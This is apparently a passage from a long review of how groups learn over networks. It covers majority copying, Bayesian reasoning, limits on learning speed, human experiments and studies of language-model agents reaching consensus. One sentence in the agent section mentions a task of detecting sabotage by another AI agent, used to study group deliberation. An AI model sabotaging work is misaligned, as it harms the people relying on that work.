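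For networks without this symmetry, the argument starts from the assumption that people in the worst possible network are right with some probability p below 1. Somebody in that network would eventually have three almost independent estimates, each right with probability close to p. The majority of the three would be right more often than p, which contradicts the assumption that people in it do no better than p. The argument doesn't show how large a network has to be.

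The royal family shows why ties must be mutual, or at least why a short chain of listening must lead back from the person heard to the listener. A line of people shows why signals must vary in strength. Suppose everyone's signal is equally strong and right two thirds of the time, and two neighbours, Ella and Finn, both have wrong signals. If Ella's other neighbour keeps announcing the right answer, Ella infers that the person beyond that neighbour has a right signal too. She now knows of two signals for each answer, so she goes by her own and stays wrong. Her neighbour's answer will never change, so she learns nothing more from it.

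In a line of 1,001 people, about 111 neighbouring pairs have two wrong signals, and careful reasoning corrects none of them. Majority copiers get stuck at the same pairs. Exact ties are probably rare in practice, since some trials are more convincing than others, but a community that exchanges only verdicts of equal strength would have this problem.

So far everyone has announced the answer they think more likely. People who also care about later rounds might hide what they know in order to learn more from others. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz illustrate this with a mad king whom all the people hear. The king hears the people, a regent and a small court, and the regent hears a larger bureaucracy. The king threatens that if any of the people say "yes" in the first two rounds, he will say "yes" forever, which would tell them nothing. They all say "no", whatever their signals, because they want to learn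 what the court and the bureaucracy know. Their own evidence is lost, so the country can reach the wrong answer however many people live in it.

People who cared only about the current round would announce their signals, and the king would learn the truth. It is unclear whether the king would carry out his threat. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz prove that people who look ahead learn the truth in large networks if nobody hears more than a fixed number of others and, whenever one person hears another, the second also hears from the first, directly or through a short chain of people.

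### When new evidence keeps arriving

Farmers get new private signals from each year's harvest, so each farmer would eventually find the truth alone. The question is how much faster they learn by watching one another.

Researchers measure this by the rate r at which mistakes die out, where the chance of a mistake after t rounds is roughly e^(−rt). A person who works alone with yes-or-no signals learns at the rate

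$$r=-\tfrac12\ln\left(1-4\delta^2\right)$$

which is 0.02 when δ = 0.1. If n people showed each other all their trials, they would learn n times as fast. But Harel, Mossel and colleagues (2014), in *Rational Groupthink*, prove that people who see only each other's choices gain very little. When signals follow a bell curve, a group of any size in which everyone sees everyone learns more slowly than four people who share their signals. In a group of n people, at most a share of 4/n of the private information gets through.

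Careful reasoners can also get stuck on a wrong answer, an effect called rational groupthink. Suppose a few early signals lead everybody to the wrong answer. Most people's own trials soon point the other way, but each person sees that nobody else has switched and takes this as evidence that the others' trials support the common answer. The group can therefore stay wrong for a long time after nearly every member has privately seen good reason to change. If a group grows while the total evidence it receives per round stays fixed, its members learn almost nothing from one another after the first round.

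*Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (Huang, Strack and Tamuz, 2023) extends the limit on learning speed to people who look ahead and to every network where information can pass from anyone to everyone else, directly or through others. In these networks, everyone learns at the same rate, because people can always imitate a neighbour who is doing better. If this rate were faster than private signals could support, what people learned from others would become so convincing that they ignored their own signals. Their choices would then reveal nothing new, so learning couldn't have been that fast. With signals that are right 90% of the time, nobody learns more than ten times as fast as they would alone, so a society of 1,000 people wastes at least 99% of its information. Huang and colleagues also calculated the first ten rounds on a line, where people were right less often than five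 people who pooled their signals.

Brandl (2025), in *The Social Learning Barrier*, proves that whatever rules people follow, even rules designed by a planner, somebody in the group learns no faster than a fixed rate. The limit therefore does not come from selfishness or impatience. For yes-or-no signals, the table gives both limits as the number of people who would learn that fast if they shared their signals.

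| Accuracy of each signal | Limit from Huang and colleagues | Limit from Brandl |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 people | 4.0 people |
| 75% | 15 people | 3.8 people |
| 90% | 8.6 people | 3.4 people |

Based on these rates alone, a farmer working alone whose trials are right 60% of the time would need about 340 seasons to reduce the chance of a mistake to one in a thousand. A thousand farmers who showed each other their results would need one season. If they saw only which seed the others planted, the slowest of them would need at least 85 seasons.

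To be right nearly every time, people must usually stick with the common answer even when their own evidence disagrees. But if they always do this, their announcements give the others no new information. If half the group instead always announced the result of their latest trial, their own answers would never become more accurate, but the other half could learn from them at a rate that grows with the size of the group.

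Brandl also shows that a large group can get arbitrarily close to the limit with everybody learning equally fast, if each person follows their own trials when these are decisive and otherwise adopts last round's most popular answer. Careful reasoners wouldn't keep to this rule, because each would do better by always following the crowd. The limit disappears if people can signal what they have learned without choosing a worse option. For example, if hybrid and old seed both came in red and yellow bags, and the colour made no difference to quality, farmers could plant the better seed every year and use the colour of the bag to report their latest trial.

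The truth may also change, for instance because pests adapt to the new seed. *Social Learning in a Changing World* (Frongillo, Schoenebeck and Tamuz, 2017) studies people who estimate a drifting number from new measurements and their neighbours' previous estimates. If everyone chooses the weights that make their own next estimate most accurate, the whole group can end up less accurate than under a well-chosen fixed rule. In a complete network, the group avoids this problem if each person also remembers a running estimate of what the truth was one round ago. The group's estimates are then as accurate as any method based on weighted averages can make them.

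### Why nobody can do all the calculations

The first two rounds are easy for careful reasoners, who announce their signals in round 1 and add up the evidence in their neighbours' announcements in round 2. From round 3, each reasoner must also work out what their neighbours heard from people the reasoner cannot hear. The direct method is to list every possible combination of signals, work out what each person would have announced under each one, and rule out the combinations that don't fit what the reasoner has heard. For 1,001 farmers with yes-or-no signals, the list has about 10³⁰¹ entries.

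Hazła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard*, show that there is probably no efficient method, working for every network, to compute what a careful reasoner should say. Their proof uses the problem of finding the smallest set of people that includes at least one end of every tie in a network. It is NP-hard even to tell networks where 85% of the people are enough from networks that need 99.9%. Hazła and colleagues turn each such network into a conversation of proportional size. In round 3, one listener should be almost certain that the answer is "yes" if the network is of the 85% type, and almost certain that it is "no" if it is of the 99.9% type. A fast way to work out what this listener should say would therefore also tell the two types of network apart.

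An approximate answer wouldn't help either, since the two cases are at opposite ends of the scale. The proof holds both when people announce yes or no and when they announce their exact degrees of belief.

The result concerns the worst networks, and Hazła and colleagues do not claim that such networks are common. The calculation is manageable if everyone also hears the people their neighbours hear, as in a complete network, or if people have numerical signals with bell-curve errors and announce their best estimates. *Efficient Bayesian Learning in Social Networks with Gaussian Estimators* (2010) shows that, in the second case, N people at most D links apart finish within 2ND rounds, and within D rounds on a tree. But the good results for yes-or-no announcements cover all mutual networks, including those where the reasoning may be too hard for anyone, so they are better read as a limit on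 what conversation could achieve than as a forecast of what people will do.

### When people choose what to test

In all these models, people receive evidence whatever they believe. Scientists, however, often stop testing a method once they think it is worse. The philosopher Kevin Zollman argued in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) that a group can therefore do better with fewer ties. In his simulations, scientists use whichever of two methods they currently think is better, share the results with their neighbours and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Those arranged in a ring settled on the better method more often than those who all shared results with one another, but they took longer.

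Suppose the old seed succeeds on half of all plots. Ten farmers know that hybrids succeed on either 51% or 49% of plots, and think both equally likely. The true figure is 51%, and each farmer plants 100 plots of hybrids in the first season. If all ten share their results, there is a 25% chance that fewer than 500 of the 1,000 plots succeed. In that case, they all return to the old seed and never get the new results on hybrids that could correct their mistake.

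On a ring, each farmer sees only 300 plots and is more likely to give up, with a chance of about 34%. But all ten give up together much less often, and those who keep planting hybrids produce evidence that can persuade the others to plant them again.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) replied in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* that having fewer ties helps only when the problem is hard, that is, when the two methods are nearly equally good, the samples are small and there are few scientists. The farmers' numbers fit this. If hybrids succeeded on 55% of plots and the alternative on 45%, the chance that ten farmers who shared everything would all give up hybrids after one season would be less than 0.1%. With 100 farmers and the original 51%, the chance would be about 2%, and having fewer ties would mostly slow everyone down.

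## What happens when people exchange answers over a network?

Real people may not copy the majority, average what they hear, or reason exactly. Experiments show how closely they follow these rules and whether a group's answers improve when its members hear one another.

In the simplest kind of experiment, one person sees the opinions of a group, which the researchers control. Becker and colleagues showed 450 online workers a photograph of a jar of sweets and asked whether it held more or fewer than 350. Each worker then saw the answers of ten simulated participants and had two chances to change their own. The workers earned 50 cents for taking part and up to 50 cents more for accuracy.

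Someone who copied the majority would switch whenever six or more of the ten disagreed, but only 30% of the workers who faced such a majority switched. More than half switched when nine of the ten disagreed, but fewer than a quarter did when the majority was smaller. Even when most of the ten agreed with them, 4% changed their answer. Most people therefore gave their own opinion more weight than any one other person's, as Mohan and Prałat had expected when the lead is narrow.

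### Villagers and students

The workers who switched may have copied the crowd, or they may have reasoned that ten opinions are better evidence than one. Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, chose networks where copying and exact reasoning lead to different answers. They recruited 665 people in 19 Indian villages and 350 students at ITAM, a university in Mexico City, and put them in groups of seven. Each group played one game on each of three networks.

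At the start of each game, the researchers picked one of two bags at random. One held five yellow balls and two blue ones, and the other held five blue and two yellow. Each player received a private signal that was right with probability 5/7, or 71%, so δ was about 0.21. All seven players guessed the bag at the same time, saw their neighbours' guesses marked on a map of the network, and guessed again. Each game ended after a random number of rounds, six on average. Players kept a record of their neighbours' earlier guesses.

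The researchers paid for one randomly chosen guess. Villagers earned 100 rupees if it was right, plus 20 for taking part, a total of just under a day's wage. Students earned 100 pesos for a right guess, plus 50 for taking part.

In this study, a player who copies follows the majority among their own last guess and their neighbours' last guesses, and keeps their own in a tie. A player who reasons exactly does the same in the second round, because the first guesses are all independent signals. In both India and Mexico, about 87% of second-round guesses followed this majority. The players conformed much more than the workers who looked at the jar, perhaps because the players knew that everyone's signal was equally reliable.

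From the third round on, the two rules can disagree. Chandrasekhar and colleagues compared them in four situations.

The first involves a clan, a group in which each member has at least as many ties inside the group as outside it. Road blocks and the earlier households of three are clans. If the members of a clan all agree and all copy, they never change their answer. Exact reasoners can sometimes work out that the clan is wrong from the fact that their neighbours keep giving the same answers.

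In the second situation, a player has a neighbour who hears everyone the player hears, and others too. Among exact reasoners, the player should copy that neighbour. In the third, which is the reverse, the neighbour can have nothing new to report after the first round, so the player should ignore the neighbour's later guesses. In the fourth, a player can already work out which answer most of the signals favoured, and should never change their guess again.

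| Behaviour that exact reasoners would avoid | Villagers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| A clan stays with a wrong answer | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| A player fails to copy a better-informed neighbour | 82.9% | 54.5% |
| A player responds to someone with nothing new to report | 93.1% | 61.4% |
| A player changes their guess after the signals have settled the question | 94.5% | 60.0% |

The first row by itself could reflect stubbornness, since people who never change their minds also stay with a wrong answer. The last row is better evidence of copying, because it covers only cases where people who copied would change their answer and people who reasoned exactly would not. The percentages for students are imprecise, since two of the four are based on only 33 and 35 cases.

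Chandrasekhar and colleagues then estimated the mixture of copiers and exact reasoners that best fits all the guesses, allowing for random mistakes. They estimated that 10% of the villagers were exact reasoners, which is statistically indistinguishable from none. Among the students, the estimate was 50%, with a margin of error of about 36 percentage points. A second method, which evaluates each decision separately, gave 10% for the villagers and 40% for the students. This method could use only the first three rounds, because by the fourth, 58% of the sessions had at least one player who faced a set of guesses that is impossible under the model.

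These percentages come from the best-fitting mixture of two rules, so anyone who followed a third rule is still counted under one of those two. The comparison between villagers and students also doesn't isolate the effect of education, since the groups differed in country, age and much else, and played six years apart.

Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2024) corrected one of the tests in *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"*. They showed that an exact reasoner shouldn't always copy a better-informed neighbour, because copying uses information one round late and the player may meanwhile hear the same news directly from somebody else. Copying is only sure to be right if the neighbour also knows more than all of the player's other neighbours. The correction changes the prediction for one position in one of the three networks but doesn't affect the experimental results.

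### Neither rule fits well

Copying often describes individual guesses better than exact reasoning does, but it poorly predicts a group's final guesses. Grimm and Mengel (2020), in *Experiments on Belief Formation in Networks*, also gave people a private signal and had them guess simultaneously and repeatedly while seeing their neighbours' guesses. They varied the network and how much the players knew about it.

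Knowing more about the network changed how many guesses were right. That shouldn't happen if people copy the majority, since they would respond only to the guesses they see. Copying still matched more individual decisions than exact reasoning did, but each rule predicted only 25 to 30% of the beliefs that groups agreed on. Grimm and Mengel conclude that people give less weight to neighbours whose information overlaps, though more crudely than an exact reasoner would.

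In another laboratory experiment, Agranov, Gillen and Persitz found that neither rule could match the data, even after they allowed for mistakes and for people who give their own opinion extra weight. They describe the behaviour that the rules fail to capture as under-reaction and under-imitation.

Network size probably matters too. Chandrasekhar and colleagues cite an experiment by Choi, Gale and Kariv (2005) in which people in networks of three behaved consistently with exact reasoning, and another study in which people in networks of four exchanged numerical estimates and counted the same evidence twice. Chandrasekhar and colleagues also calculated that, with seven players, a computer would take about 377 million years to predict the behaviour of exact reasoners who also allow for other people's mistakes.

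### How many people might get stuck

Clans are common in real villages, so copying could leave many people wrong. Chandrasekhar and colleagues simulated majority copying on the information networks of 75 Indian villages, with private signals that were right 60% of the time. On average, about 20 to 25% of households got stuck on the wrong answer, and in one village more than 45% did.

The villages were also far from being expanders. Every village had a λ of at least 0.6, far above the limit of 1/60 in Feldman and colleagues' consensus theorem when δ = 0.1. That limit is stricter than necessary, but the simulations suggest that many households would get stuck.

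Chandrasekhar and colleagues suggest holding village meetings so that people from different groups talk to each other. They also suspect that people who depend on one another for loans and favours form clans because it is easier to hold someone to a promise when their friends know each other. If so, wrong answers would last longest in the communities with the weakest banks and courts.

### When people exchange numbers

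Researchers have long disagreed about whether talking helps people make better numerical estimates. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 people six factual questions and let some of them see others' estimates before revising their own. The estimates became more alike, but the group's average did not become more accurate.

Whether this is a loss depends on what the estimates are for. For any set of estimates, the following equation holds exactly:

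$$(\text{error of the average})^2=\text{average squared error}-\text{variance of the estimates}$$

Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 40, 80 and 90. Their average is 70, so its squared error is 900. The individual squared errors are 3,600, 400 and 100. These average 1,367, which is the group's squared error plus the variance of the guesses, 467. If all three then adopt the average of 70, the variance drops to zero and the average individual squared error drops to 900. The members' guesses are then more accurate on average, but the group's estimate is no better. Becker and colleagues note that a reply to Lorenz and his co-authors made this point about the Lorenz data.

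The group's average can also improve if the people with the best estimates revise the least. Suppose the person who guessed 90 in the example moves only half as far towards the average in each round as the other two. That person then has twice as much influence as either of the others, and the group settles on 75 instead of 70.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found this pattern in people. Mahjabin and Baten (2025), in *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks*, count 992 participants and 34 questions in the network part of that experiment. In decentralised networks, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the average estimate tended to move towards the truth. In a centralised network such as a star, the average tends to move towards the central person's estimate, accurate or not.

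The improvement is neither universal nor large. When Becker and colleagues reanalysed the data, the average had become more accurate in 68% of the trials by Becker, Brackbill and Centola and in 72% of those by Lorenz and his co-authors. The 72% figure doesn't contradict the Lorenz team's original conclusion, because it measures how often the average improved, not by how much. In one trial, a group's average estimate of the calories in a 729-calorie meal rose from 435 to 466, which removed about a tenth of the error.

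Recent studies have mostly reused older data of this kind. Mahjabin and Baten took people's starting estimates and their tendency to revise them from four earlier experiments, then simulated what would happen if everyone were more intellectually humble. They modeled humility as judging evidence better and caring less about party loyalty. The simulated groups made smaller errors. But participants in the original experiments never gave each other evidence, so Mahjabin and Baten assumed how good the evidence in the simulations would be, and the result still needs to be tested with people.

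Thompson, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention*, ask whether people respond to everyone they hear. In their model, a person attends to one randomly chosen source at a time and then either ignores it or moves some distance towards it. They fitted the model to 15 datasets, and adding these features improved predictions on 14.

Researchers can be misled if they ignore which opinions a person pays attention to. Suppose someone at 50 sees two other estimates, 60 and 10, and moves to 55. The average of the other two is 35, so the person seems to be moving away from other people's opinions, when in fact they moved towards the one they paid attention to. The averaging model assumes that people move in proportion to the distance between opinions. Thompson and colleagues also found that accounting for attention changed the conclusion about whether this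 holds in more than half of the datasets. They note that in controlled experiments the most common response to another opinion is often no change.

### When people exchange yes-or-no answers

The best evidence on repeated yes-or-no answers comes from the main experiment by Becker and colleagues. They divided 1,200 online workers into 60 groups of 20. Each group answered one question, such as whether more or fewer than 60% of Americans think that science and technology improve their lives. Everyone answered alone, saw the others' answers and a tally, answered again, saw the new answers, and answered a third time. The network was therefore complete, and everyone updated simultaneously. Participants earned 50 cents, plus 15 cents for each correct answer in the first two rounds and 20 cents for a correct answer in the third.

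| Majority before the exchange | Groups | Became more accurate | Became less accurate | Did not change | Average change in share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 33 | 27 | 0 | 6 | +9.3 percentage points |
| Wrong | 26 | 4 | 17 | 5 | −6.3 percentage points |

The remaining group had started evenly split, and it became less accurate.

Three of the four groups that recovered from a wrong majority were answering the same question, about the stock market value of Coca-Cola. Becker and colleagues suspect that some people looked it up, since participants had three minutes in the main experiment and only one in the pretest. On the other four questions, only one of 21 groups with a wrong majority became more accurate.

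Exchange therefore enlarged majorities whether they were right or wrong, as the theory predicts when everyone hears everyone and updates at once. But the real groups moved by less than ten percentage points after two exchanges, whereas people who copied the majority would all have agreed after one.

The results for the jar of sweets suggest why. Suppose 12 people in a group of 20 are wrong and eight are right. If a fifth of the minority and one in 20 of the majority switch, then on average 1.6 people join the majority and 0.6 leave it. The wrong answer gains one vote and goes from 60% to 65%.

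These rates also imply that the majority would stop growing before everyone agreed. If people in the minority switch at the rate F_min and people in the majority at the rate F_maj, the two flows balance when the majority's share of the group is

$$\frac{F_{\min}}{F_{\min}+F_{\mathrm{maj}}}$$

With the 30% and 4% that Becker and colleagues measured, this is 88%. So even when everyone hears everyone, about one person in eight would be in the minority at any time, though not always the same person. This estimate is rough because people switch more often when the majority is very large.

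Of the people who started with the right answer, 13% revised it, compared with 21% of those who started out wrong. A difference like this can improve the average of numerical estimates, but it wasn't enough with yes-or-no answers, because whether someone switched depended more on whether the group agreed with them than on whether they were right.

The final agreement can be misleading. In one group, 53% of members had the wrong answer at first, so replacing one or two people could have reversed the majority. After the exchange, 74% had the wrong answer. Anyone who saw only the final vote would have thought the group was fairly sure.

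Becker and colleagues' experiment tests what happens to a majority once it exists, not whether a crowd with a small accuracy advantage reaches the truth. It also doesn't show how often groups go wrong, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that would produce some wrong majorities. The jar in the photograph held 797 sweets, but the typical guess was about 350, so most people underestimated the number and wrongly answered no when asked whether it held more than 500. On such a question, people's private signals are worse than a coin flip, so even a secret ballot would probably go wrong.

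### Discussing numbers before a vote

People could also exchange numerical estimates and vote only at the end. Becker and colleagues' rule for this case is that the majority grows unless the threshold lies between the group's initial median and its final average. They tested it on data from Lorenz and colleagues, from Becker, Brackbill and Centola, and from a third experiment, by Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2015), in which 92 people answered 16 questions.

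The participants in these experiments never voted, so Becker and colleagues calculated how they would have voted at 99 thresholds, before and after the exchange. The theory correctly predicted whether the majority would grow or shrink in 79%, 84% and 76% of cases respectively. 21% of the answers lay between their group's initial median and final average. If the threshold were equally likely to fall at any person's answer, the exchange would therefore enlarge the majority about 79% of the time.

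In the calorie trial, real people behaved like the team in the earlier database example. At first, 74% would have voted that the meal had fewer than 600 calories, which was wrong. After they exchanged answers, 84% would have voted that way, even though the average estimate had moved closer to the truth.

Letting people talk freely doesn't seem to change much. In the experiment by Gürçay and colleagues, people could chat and see how confident the others were, but majorities grew and shrank much as they did in the other two experiments. Becker and colleagues also cite an analysis of jury records in which the majority usually won. A good argument may still persuade a group to abandon a wrong answer, but Becker and colleagues expect this to be the exception.

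### Hearing more people can make a group less accurate

Feldman and colleagues warned that dense networks let a few early speakers mislead everyone. Dasaratha and He (2019) tested a version of this with 1,040 online workers in *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*. In each trial, 40 people took turns guessing which of two equally likely answers was right. Their private signals varied in strength and alone would have let them guess correctly 69% of the time. Each person also had a 25% chance of seeing each earlier guess in the sparse networks and a 75% chance in the dense ones.

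There were 130 trials of each kind. Each worker took part in ten of them, always in the same place in the order, and earned 25 cents plus 25 cents per correct guess, for an average of $2.08.

| | Sparse networks | Dense networks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the 10th to 20th speakers | 72.2% | 73.2% |
| Accuracy of the last eight speakers | 77.9% | 73.3% |
| Accuracy when the last eight went against their own signal | 81.9% | 71.3% |

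By the end, people on the sparse networks gained about twice as much from hearing others as people on the dense ones did. The difference would arise by chance about one time in 40. But average accuracy across all 40 speakers was about the same on both kinds of network, because the early speakers did slightly better on the dense ones.

As in the theory of random networks, the likely reason is that more people speak before they can see anyone else's answer on sparse networks (about four) than on dense ones (between one and two). Consistent with this, each misleading signal among the first eight speakers reduced the accuracy of the last eight by 2.5 percentage points more on dense networks than on sparse ones, although this estimate is less certain.

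Dasaratha and He then checked whether density itself was the problem. In a second experiment, with 624 people, the first 32 speakers in each trial saw nobody's guesses, and later speakers saw only guesses from those 32. These guesses were therefore independent, and later speakers who saw more of them did better. They were right 72.5% of the time with a 75% chance of seeing each guess, and 68.2% with a 25% chance.

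The last eight speakers in the first experiment were right far less often than they could have been. On the dense networks, exact reasoners in their place would have been right at least 96.8% of the time. People who wrongly assumed that every guess they saw was an independent signal would have been right about 88% of the time on the sparse networks and 78% on the dense ones. The real speakers did worse than that because they relied heavily on their own signals, going against them only 37% as often as people who made this mistake would have.

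### Minorities that last

The theory also predicts that clusters of people who disagree with the majority can persist on sparse networks. This happens even when everyone wants to agree. In the conformity game, which Latané and L'Herrou introduced in 1996, players choose between two options, such as red and blue, and earn a reward if they choose the same one as most of their group.

*Experimental Evidence for Dynamic Social Impact* (Latané and Bourgeois, 1996) studied 744 people who played this game by e-mail in groups of 24. The groups discussed four to ten topics over five sessions, two per week. Neighbours came to make the same choices, and the majority grew, but minorities survived. Choices on unrelated topics also became correlated, as they would if the same neighbours influenced each other on every topic.

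Everybody in the minority lost the reward, so they would have had a good reason to switch if they had known they were in the minority. But someone inside a cluster hears mostly from people who agree, and takes the cluster's opinion for the whole group's. Road blocks and clans work the same way. Because red and blue were equally good, the game can show that disagreement lasts, but not whether the lasting majority tends to be right.

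### Predictions that people have yet to test

None of these experiments reproduces one-at-a-time updating, in which people speak in a random order and can later change their minds. The villagers, the students and the groups of 20 all updated simultaneously. Dasaratha and He's participants took turns, but each guessed only once per trial, so the experiment had no equivalent of the final phase of Mohan and Prałat's proof, in which early speakers correct themselves after hearing the rest.

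Stubbornness could also make the theory's predictions for one-at-a-time updating too pessimistic. On a complete network, people who follow any lead, however small, all repeat the first speaker. Suppose instead that they announce their private signals until one answer is ahead by k people, and only then follow it. The chance that everyone ends up right is then

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\dfrac{1/2-\delta}{1/2+\delta}\right)^{k}}$$

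With δ = 0.1, this is 60% for k = 1, as before, but 77% for k = 3 and 88% for k = 5. The workers who looked at the jar mostly ignored small majorities, so a real crowd might reveal many more signals before it starts to copy. The experiments don't show whether people who speak in turn would wait that long, or how long they would keep a wrong signal afterwards.

The theorems mostly concern large networks, but the largest groups in these experiments had 40 people. The theory also predicts that errors last forever in clans and other stuck groups, while most of the experiments with right and wrong answers stopped after three guesses or about six rounds.

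Some of the theory's most surprising predictions would be easy to test in small groups. For example, if 40 people have signals that are right 60% of the time, speak one at a time, and copy the majority, the chance that everyone ends up wrong is 40% on a complete network and about 20% on a star. Testing 100 groups on each network would probably be enough to detect this difference.

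## What happens when the agents are language models?

Researchers can use language models, the programs behind chatbots, to run controlled experiments on repeated announcements. Each copy of a model, called an agent, has its own instructions, reads its neighbours' messages and announces an answer. The experimenter can choose who hears whom, assign the starting opinions, and ask one copy the same question thousands of times.

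### Ten thousand groups

El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, ran more than 10,000 groups. Nearly all had 32 agents that updated simultaneously for eight rounds. In 6,400 groups, the agents chose between two answers to a competition maths problem. Most of the others discussed political statements, which have no right answer. Each group used one of four models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemma-3n-E4B, Qwen3.5-9B or Llama-3.1-8B.

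To make the agents differ, El and colleagues gave each one the worked solution to a different maths problem. Agents had to answer immediately, without working anything out. Beforehand, El and colleagues asked every agent each candidate question eight times and kept the questions on which the answers varied most, since discussion can't change agents that always answer alike.

In each round, each agent announced the majority of five sampled answers and wrote two sentences supporting it. It read its neighbours' latest messages in two lists, one from colleagues it "tends to agree with" and one from colleagues it "tends to disagree with". On the random networks, agents had 3.5 neighbours on average.

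With all four models, more groups moved from a wrong majority to a right one than the other way round. In the settings where majorities changed most often, 11 to 12% of groups began with a clear majority and ended with a near-even split or a majority for the other answer.

El and colleagues then fitted a rule to the individual announcements. Let F_A and F_B be the numbers of friendly neighbours announcing answers A and B, and U_A and U_B the numbers of unfriendly ones. The agent announces A with probability

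$$\sigma\bigl(a\,(F_A-F_B)+c\,(U_A-U_B)+g\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here g is the agent's own leaning, which depends on its instructions and the question but not on what it hears. The table gives the weights for the maths problems. The last column assumes the agent has no leaning.

| Model | Weight a of a friendly neighbour | Weight c of an unfriendly neighbour | Chance of following a friendly majority of one |
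|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.03 | 0.18 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.94 | 0.36 | 87% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.91 | 0.51 | 87% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 1.25 | 0.73 | 78% |

This is a softened version of majority dynamics. If a were very large, agents would always follow the majority of their friendly neighbours, and g would matter only in a tie, as the private signal does. These agents followed narrow majorities far more readily than the people who judged the jar of sweets did, perhaps because the agents' instructions didn't include their own previous answers.

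On the maths problems, the rule predicted the next round's announcements with 76 to 86% accuracy, on a scale where always predicting "no change" scores 50%. When it predicted all eight rounds from the starting opinions, it scored 61 to 69%. Some of the error is unavoidable, since four runs of the same group often ended differently.

In a smaller test, GPT-4o-mini agents revised their answers at random times instead of all at once. But they had all announced an answer before the first revision, so the test had no initial silence.

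### Why the groups moved towards the right answer

El and colleagues' explanation is that correct neighbours have more influence. When they fitted separate weights for correct and incorrect neighbours, a correct friendly neighbour had 11 to 17% more weight than an incorrect one, depending on the model. Fukushima (2026) reanalysed the 6,400 maths groups in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* and offered a different explanation.

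A correct starting majority often won because the question was easy for the model. Depending on the model, the question accounted for between 50% and 99.5% of the variation in how many agents started out right, and it also affected the outcome. On one easy question, groups in which 15% of agents started out right reached the right answer in all 32 runs. Groups that started about 40% right almost always reached the right consensus on some questions and the wrong one on others.

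With Gemma, the correlation between the starting share and the outcome was 0.80 across all groups but only 0.04 among groups given the same question. With GPT-4o-mini, the correlation was 0.30 across all groups and barely lower, at 0.27, among groups given the same question. These data therefore can't show how large a starting majority must be to win.

Fukushima also estimated how much a correct message counts relative to a wrong one, using 43,500 announcements per model. The four estimates ranged from 0.90 to 1.18, and each margin of error included 1, meaning equal weight. This doesn't rule out the difference El and colleagues found, because three of the estimates were above 1 and 40 questions are too few to detect a gap of 10 or 15% reliably. The agents' own leanings were much easier to detect, and Fukushima concludes that the pull towards the truth comes from those leanings.

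A language model agent answers the question afresh in each round, so its leaning affects every round, unlike a private signal under majority dynamics. The repeated influence helps a group escape a wrong majority if most agents lean toward the correct answer, and otherwise undermines a correct majority.

### Copies of one model make the same mistakes

Copies of one model violate the theorems' assumption that private signals are independent, because they tend to get the same questions wrong. If every agent had the same chance of being right on every question, differences between questions would explain only a few percent of the variation in the share of agents that start out correct.

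Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on two thirds of questions and 20% of the time on the rest. A single agent is right 70% of the time. If the agents' errors were independent, the majority of a large crowd would almost never be wrong. But the majority of a thousand copies of the model is right on the first two thirds of questions and wrong on the others, so it is right about 67% of the time, slightly less often than one agent.

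In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) tested how much the mix of models matters. They put three agents in a chat room and had them talk until they agreed or ten rounds had passed. The agents ran on small models from three companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

One task was to estimate the number of disks in a photographed jar. The average of the three agents' separate estimates was typically off by a factor of about 2.8, and the number they agreed on after discussion was typically off by a factor of about 2.5. Discussion also improved their ratings of conference papers, their detection of sabotage by another AI agent, and their football forecasts. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also tested groups of three copies of one model on the jars and the papers, and discussion did not improve these groups' results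 on either task.

The experiment shows that shared errors make a group less accurate, since only the mix of models changed. When three copies of a model misjudge a jar in the same way, none of them has a better estimate to share. The experiment doesn't test majority dynamics, because these agents gave reasons and mostly exchanged numbers.

### A predicted threshold that failed

Fukushima ran new groups and assigned the starting opinions to separate the effect of a starting majority from the difficulty of the question. Each agent could read only some of the others, and the aim was to predict the outcome from measurements on single agents.

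The main model was llama3.1:8b, which has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. That is small by current standards. In 31,824 separate queries, an agent read up to 12 messages for and against a claim about the climate, then judged whether the claim was true. Its chance of being right closely followed the rule

$$\sigma\bigl(h+r_k\,\ell-w_k\,(k-\ell)\bigr)$$

where k is the number of messages, ℓ is the number that support the right answer, and h is the agent's leaning before it reads anything. The weights r and w depend on how many messages the agent reads.

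| Messages read (k) | Weight of a right message (r) | Weight of a wrong message (w) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.11 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.04 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| 12 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

Each message has less influence on an agent as the number of messages grows. With three or more messages, a wrong message has more influence than a right one.

On average, the agents leaned towards the right answer. Fukushima calculated, using a version of the rule with constant weights, that a wrong consensus could not last if agents read fewer than 6.4 of the 31 others on average. An agent that read three wrong messages and no right ones would still give the right answer about 27% of the time, which would be enough to gradually bring the others round to the right answer. With nine wrong messages, an agent would give the right answer only about 1% of the time, and the wrong consensus would last.

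Fukushima recorded this prediction before running any groups, and it failed. In 1,414 runs, each with 32 agents and eight rounds, the right answer won less than half the time from every starting point. Even when 24 of the 32 agents started with the right answer, it won only 28 to 45% of the time.

Reading fewer sources helped a little. When at most a quarter of the agents started out right, the share of runs that ended in a wrong consensus fell from 98% when each agent read about ten sources to 75% when each read about four. But for four sources, the original rule had predicted a wrong consensus in only 0.1% of such runs.

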